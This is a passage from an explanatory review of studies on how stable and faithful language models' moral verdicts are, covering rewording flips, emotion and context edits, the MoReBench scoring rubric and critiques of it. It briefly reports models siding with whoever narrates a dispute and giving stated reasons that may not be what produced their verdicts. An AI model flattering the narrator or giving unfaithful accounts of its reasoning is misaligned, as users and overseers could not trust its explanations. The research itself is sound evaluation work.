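- Six persuasive edits added a sentence meant to push the verdict one way, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a change of narration | Flips after persuasive edits | Unedited cases where three runs did not all agree |
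|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The 7.5% and 8.3% figures measure different things, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface flips as noise because the first is lower. The last column counts a case if any of three runs differed, while the flip rates compare one new verdict with the majority of three earlier ones. If a model wavers between two verdicts on the same case, a new run will differ from the earlier majority only a third to two thirds as often as three runs will fail to agree. For example, if a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, a new run will differ from the majority 12% of the time, and three runs will fail to agree 27% of the time.

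On that basis, we should expect about 3% to 6% of verdicts to flip by chance, so the surface edits seem to have had a small real effect. Some of that effect may be legitimate, because a sentence that Gemini classed as minor may have mattered. Changing the narration flipped 24.3% of verdicts, which is well above chance on either calculation.

The persuasive edits are harder to interpret. In one post, a man's girlfriend, who gets anxious from caffeine, asks him for a cup of Earl Grey, and he tries to discourage her. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The new sentence doesn't change what he did, but a reader could take it as a sign that he isn't listening to her. Another edit, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", adds a fact. Before calling a flip a failure,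 a researcher has to judge whether the edit was morally relevant.

### Does a new narrator change the evidence?

The same difficulty affects the most striking result. One narrator writes that an ex-boyfriend "said keep the chair". In the third-person version, the partner "told the main person to keep the chair". A sensible reader might well trust the second version more, because a neutral narrator confirms the gift, whereas the only witness in the original is someone who would like to keep the chair. Neutral language also removes the narrator's tone, which could have shown regret or contempt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their retellings can subtly change who seems responsible and how prominent an intention is.

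Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts, and both found the central conflict intact in every one. But one reviewer reported unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. Their rate of agreement implies that only one post was on both lists, so people evidently find such changes hard to spot.

The first-person retellings flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person ones. A less trustworthy witness cannot explain the first-person flips, because those retellings kept the same narrator. However, the question also changed. The models chose labels such as "You're the Asshole" for the original posts, but decided who was "in the wrong" in the first-person retellings and who was "at fault" in the third-person ones. Someone can be in the wrong without being an asshole, so part of the 24.3% may be due to the labels. A cleaner experiment would keep the labels fixed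 and also show both versions to people, whose verdicts might change too.

### Changing only the way of asking

The researchers also tested how the instructions affected verdicts, using 1,200 of the original and rewritten posts. In one setup the models gave a verdict and then an explanation, in another they explained first, and in a third they received the instructions in a separate field that developers use for standing instructions. These changes added no evidence about the dispute, yet verdicts agreed across the setups only 67.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55.

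Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how a model is asked for a verdict matters more than any change to the story. The comparison is not quite fair, because they chose the 1,200 posts so that four kinds of verdict were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other person, and those verdicts were the most stable, so the smaller sample had a larger share of posts whose verdicts were likely to change. But this can hardly explain why GPT-4.1, which rarely gave different verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, changed 39% of its verdicts on unedited posts when the instructions moved to the separate field.

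When the models received only the post, with no instructions, they mostly gave sympathetic advice. Another model sorted these replies into verdicts. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% contained no verdict. The sorting was imperfect, but this condition is closer than the others to what happens when a person types a quarrel into a chatbot.

### Results on newer models

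Newer models have replaced all four of these. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on ten pairs of reworded cases. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten of the pairs. Ten pairs are too few to show that these models are steadier than the older ones, because a model that changed its verdict on 10% of rewordings would still have a 35% chance of getting through all ten without a change.

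Training can make a model more consistent without making its verdicts depend more on the facts. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue about moral cases, with its own scores as the reward. Swapping the order of the two options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous cases before the training and 6.6% after. The researchers also gave it disputes told from each side in turn. It sided with whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of them before the training and 44.0% after. A model could pass every test of rewording by always siding with the narrator, regardless of what anyone in the dispute did.

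### Changing a fact that matters

The makers of Delphi tested whether its verdicts changed when they added circumstances to a simple action. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this more systematically with 22 models. In one of their cases, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The variations spell out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with the agent's own family.

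Instead of counting flips, they measured a change in probability:

shift = P(break the rule | changed case) − P(break the rule | original case).

Each probability came from 60 answers, spread over three ways of asking and both orders of the options to largely cancel out the effects of chance and wording. Nearly all the models became more likely to choose breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

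A survey of 132 people on 20 of the cases found shifts similar in size to the models'. People responded most to the change of relationship (12.2 points), then to vivid suffering (10.5) and least to explicit benefits (8.3), whereas most of the models responded most to explicit benefits.

Agreeing with people on the original cases did not guarantee that a model's verdicts would shift as people's did when the cases were changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the survey on half of the original cases, but its shifts after a change of relationship correlated at only 0.09 with people's. OpenHermes, a small model, matched the survey on just 35% of the original cases, yet its shifts correlated with people's at 0.52 when benefits were made explicit and 0.61 when suffering was made vivid. With at most 20 cases, a correlation must reach about 0.45 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so these figures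 cannot be used to rank the models.

It is also debatable whether a model should copy people here, because the survey shows only which facts affect people's judgments, not which facts should. Someone who thinks every life counts equally, for example, would say that the hostages' being your family is no reason to kill for them.

### Adding an emotion

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, made a smaller change. They took 4,678 contested situations from Social Chemistry, one of Delphi's sources, and had GPT-5.1 add a positive or negative emotion to each. "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy…" or "Feeling remorse, I am buying…". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. Four people did the same for 100 of the situations.

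| Rater | Average shift with a positive emotion | Average shift with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Most of the models rated an act less acceptable when the person doing it felt bad, while human raters on average rated it slightly more acceptable. Saim and Jiang suggest that people may take a negative emotion as a sign of extenuating circumstances. They conclude that the models' judgments don't match people's.

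Four raters are too few to conclude much about people. Their individual shifts for negative emotions were −0.26, +0.08, +0.31 and +0.85. Without the last rater, the average falls from +0.25 to +0.04. The raters also saw all three versions of each situation and could have worked out what the researchers were testing. The evidence that small models shift a great deal is much firmer and doesn't depend on the human ratings.

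The emotion is also sometimes relevant, because one of the templates begins "Out of [emotion]", which gives the agent a motive. Punishing a child out of anger differs from punishing her out of love, just as speeding to hide cocaine differs from speeding to hide a gift.

A second experiment largely avoids this objection. It used groups of four claims from ETHICS, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, the speaker expects a dinner out from a boyfriend. One version gives the couple's anniversary as the reason, and another says that the speaker cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims, so the reasonable ones should still be rated above the unreasonable ones. Depending on the model and the emotion, the order reversed in 3% to 20% of the groups. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash the rate was 3% to 4%, which could be chance, since ratings of the same text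 also vary from run to run.

### The facsimile problem

People have written about the trolley cases for decades, and language models train on much of that text. A model could therefore give the usual verdicts on the switch and push cases, with a fluent account of means and side effects, by reproducing what people have written. Haas and colleagues, in *Nature*, call this the facsimile problem. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether a model has responded to the moral reasons in a case or imitated how people talk about such cases.

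UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university where one of the paper's authors teaches, describes the paper's proposed tests. One kind uses new cases in which the answer that seems obvious is wrong. An example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Presumably, a model that relied on familiar associations would treat this as incest, though no relatives have had sex.

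Another kind of test varies many details of the same case, some relevant and some not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, so a competent model's verdict should change when that detail is added. It should not change when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday. The researchers also want each case repeated in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They add that some tests may have to be specific to a culture, since norms differ between cultures.

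A sufficiently good imitator would pass all of these tests, but each new variation makes imitation harder, because the model needs the right answer to a case that nobody has written about. If a model's verdicts changed with the relevant facts, and only with those, across thousands of unfamiliar cases, we would have good grounds for predicting its verdict on the next one, whether or not we called the ability imitation.

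### How MoReBench scores reasoning

Another approach is to examine the reasoning itself. *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with at least 20 criteria for judging an analysis. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote the 23,018 criteria and weighted each from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviewed every list.

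A language model judges which criteria a response meets. A perfect response, which meets every positive criterion and no negative one, scores 100, and the opposite scores 0. We can write such a score as

score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight,

ignoring minus signs when adding up the weights. Suppose the criteria for the meal are considering the friend's feelings (+3), considering honesty (+2), suggesting something polite and true to say (+1) and advising the user to humiliate the friend (−3). A response that meets the first and third and avoids the last scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 3) / 9, or about 78.

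An empty response would score 33 on this example because it contains nothing humiliating. Negative criteria carry about 10% of the weight across the benchmark, so the overall effect is small. It may still help explain why the 14 models tested did best at avoiding harmful advice, where they satisfied 81% of the criteria on average, compared with 48% for weighing considerations against one another.

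The score does not depend on the verdict. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets received almost the same average score, so the criteria seem fair to both sides. Because both averages were well short of full marks, a middling score does not necessarily indicate bad reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that many of the criteria are too specific. Some combine several demands, or require a response to make a point in one particular way. They used two language models to help rewrite 44% of the criteria to meet the benchmark's own guidelines, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This undermines the claim that the models reason badly, but the new scores may be too high. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the revised test barely separates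 weak models from strong ones.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A stated reason is faithful if it actually led to the verdict. MoReBench scores cannot show whether a reason is faithful, since a model might reach a verdict first and then write an excellent argument for it. Zhu and Lazar say that their results do not resolve the question either.

How much this matters depends on the model's role. In about 59% of the dilemmas in MoReBench, the model advises a user. If it gives good reasons for eating the meal, the user can check them, and it makes little difference where they came from. In the other 41%, the model has to act by itself, and unfaithful reasons are dangerous because people would rely on them to predict what it will do next.

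Chiu and colleagues graded the models' thinking traces, the notes that some models write before they answer, because these might reveal more than the answers. However, the available traces for models from companies such as OpenAI tend to be summaries written by a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have scored low partly because its summaries left things out. Models with better traces did not clearly give better final answers. The correlation across models was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and with so few models either could be due to chance.

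Other evidence suggests that explanations can leave out what changed a verdict. When Shaw and colleagues put irrelevant emotional stories before Reddit disputes, the probabilities of some verdicts shifted by as much as 28 percentage points. Yet the moral values mentioned in the models' explanations did not change significantly, at least as measured by a program that recognises only five broad kinds of value.

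Madur asked each model to name the ethical theory behind its verdict, and compared its answers with its reasoning mode on and off. The verdict changed in 1% to 9% of cases and the theory in 9% to 19%, though the theory had more room to vary because the models had six theories to choose from and only two verdicts. The reasoning mode may have had little to do with the changes in theory, since the named theory also varied in 4% to 22% of cases when Madur repeated the question with the same settings. If a model keeps its verdict but switches its theory from duties to consequences, the theory seems to have been added after the verdict.

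A better test of faithfulness is to remove the stated reason from the case. Suppose a model's verdict is that Ned acted wrongly, and its stated reason is that he used a man's body to slow the train. We can turn Ned's case into Oscar's by putting a heavy object behind the man, so that the object slows the train instead. If the verdict changes to permissible, the stated reason probably mattered. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason may have played no part in it, or a second reason, such as a rule against steering a train towards anyone, may have been enough by itself. Likewise, both factories polluted the lake, but stopping only one would not have saved the village's water.
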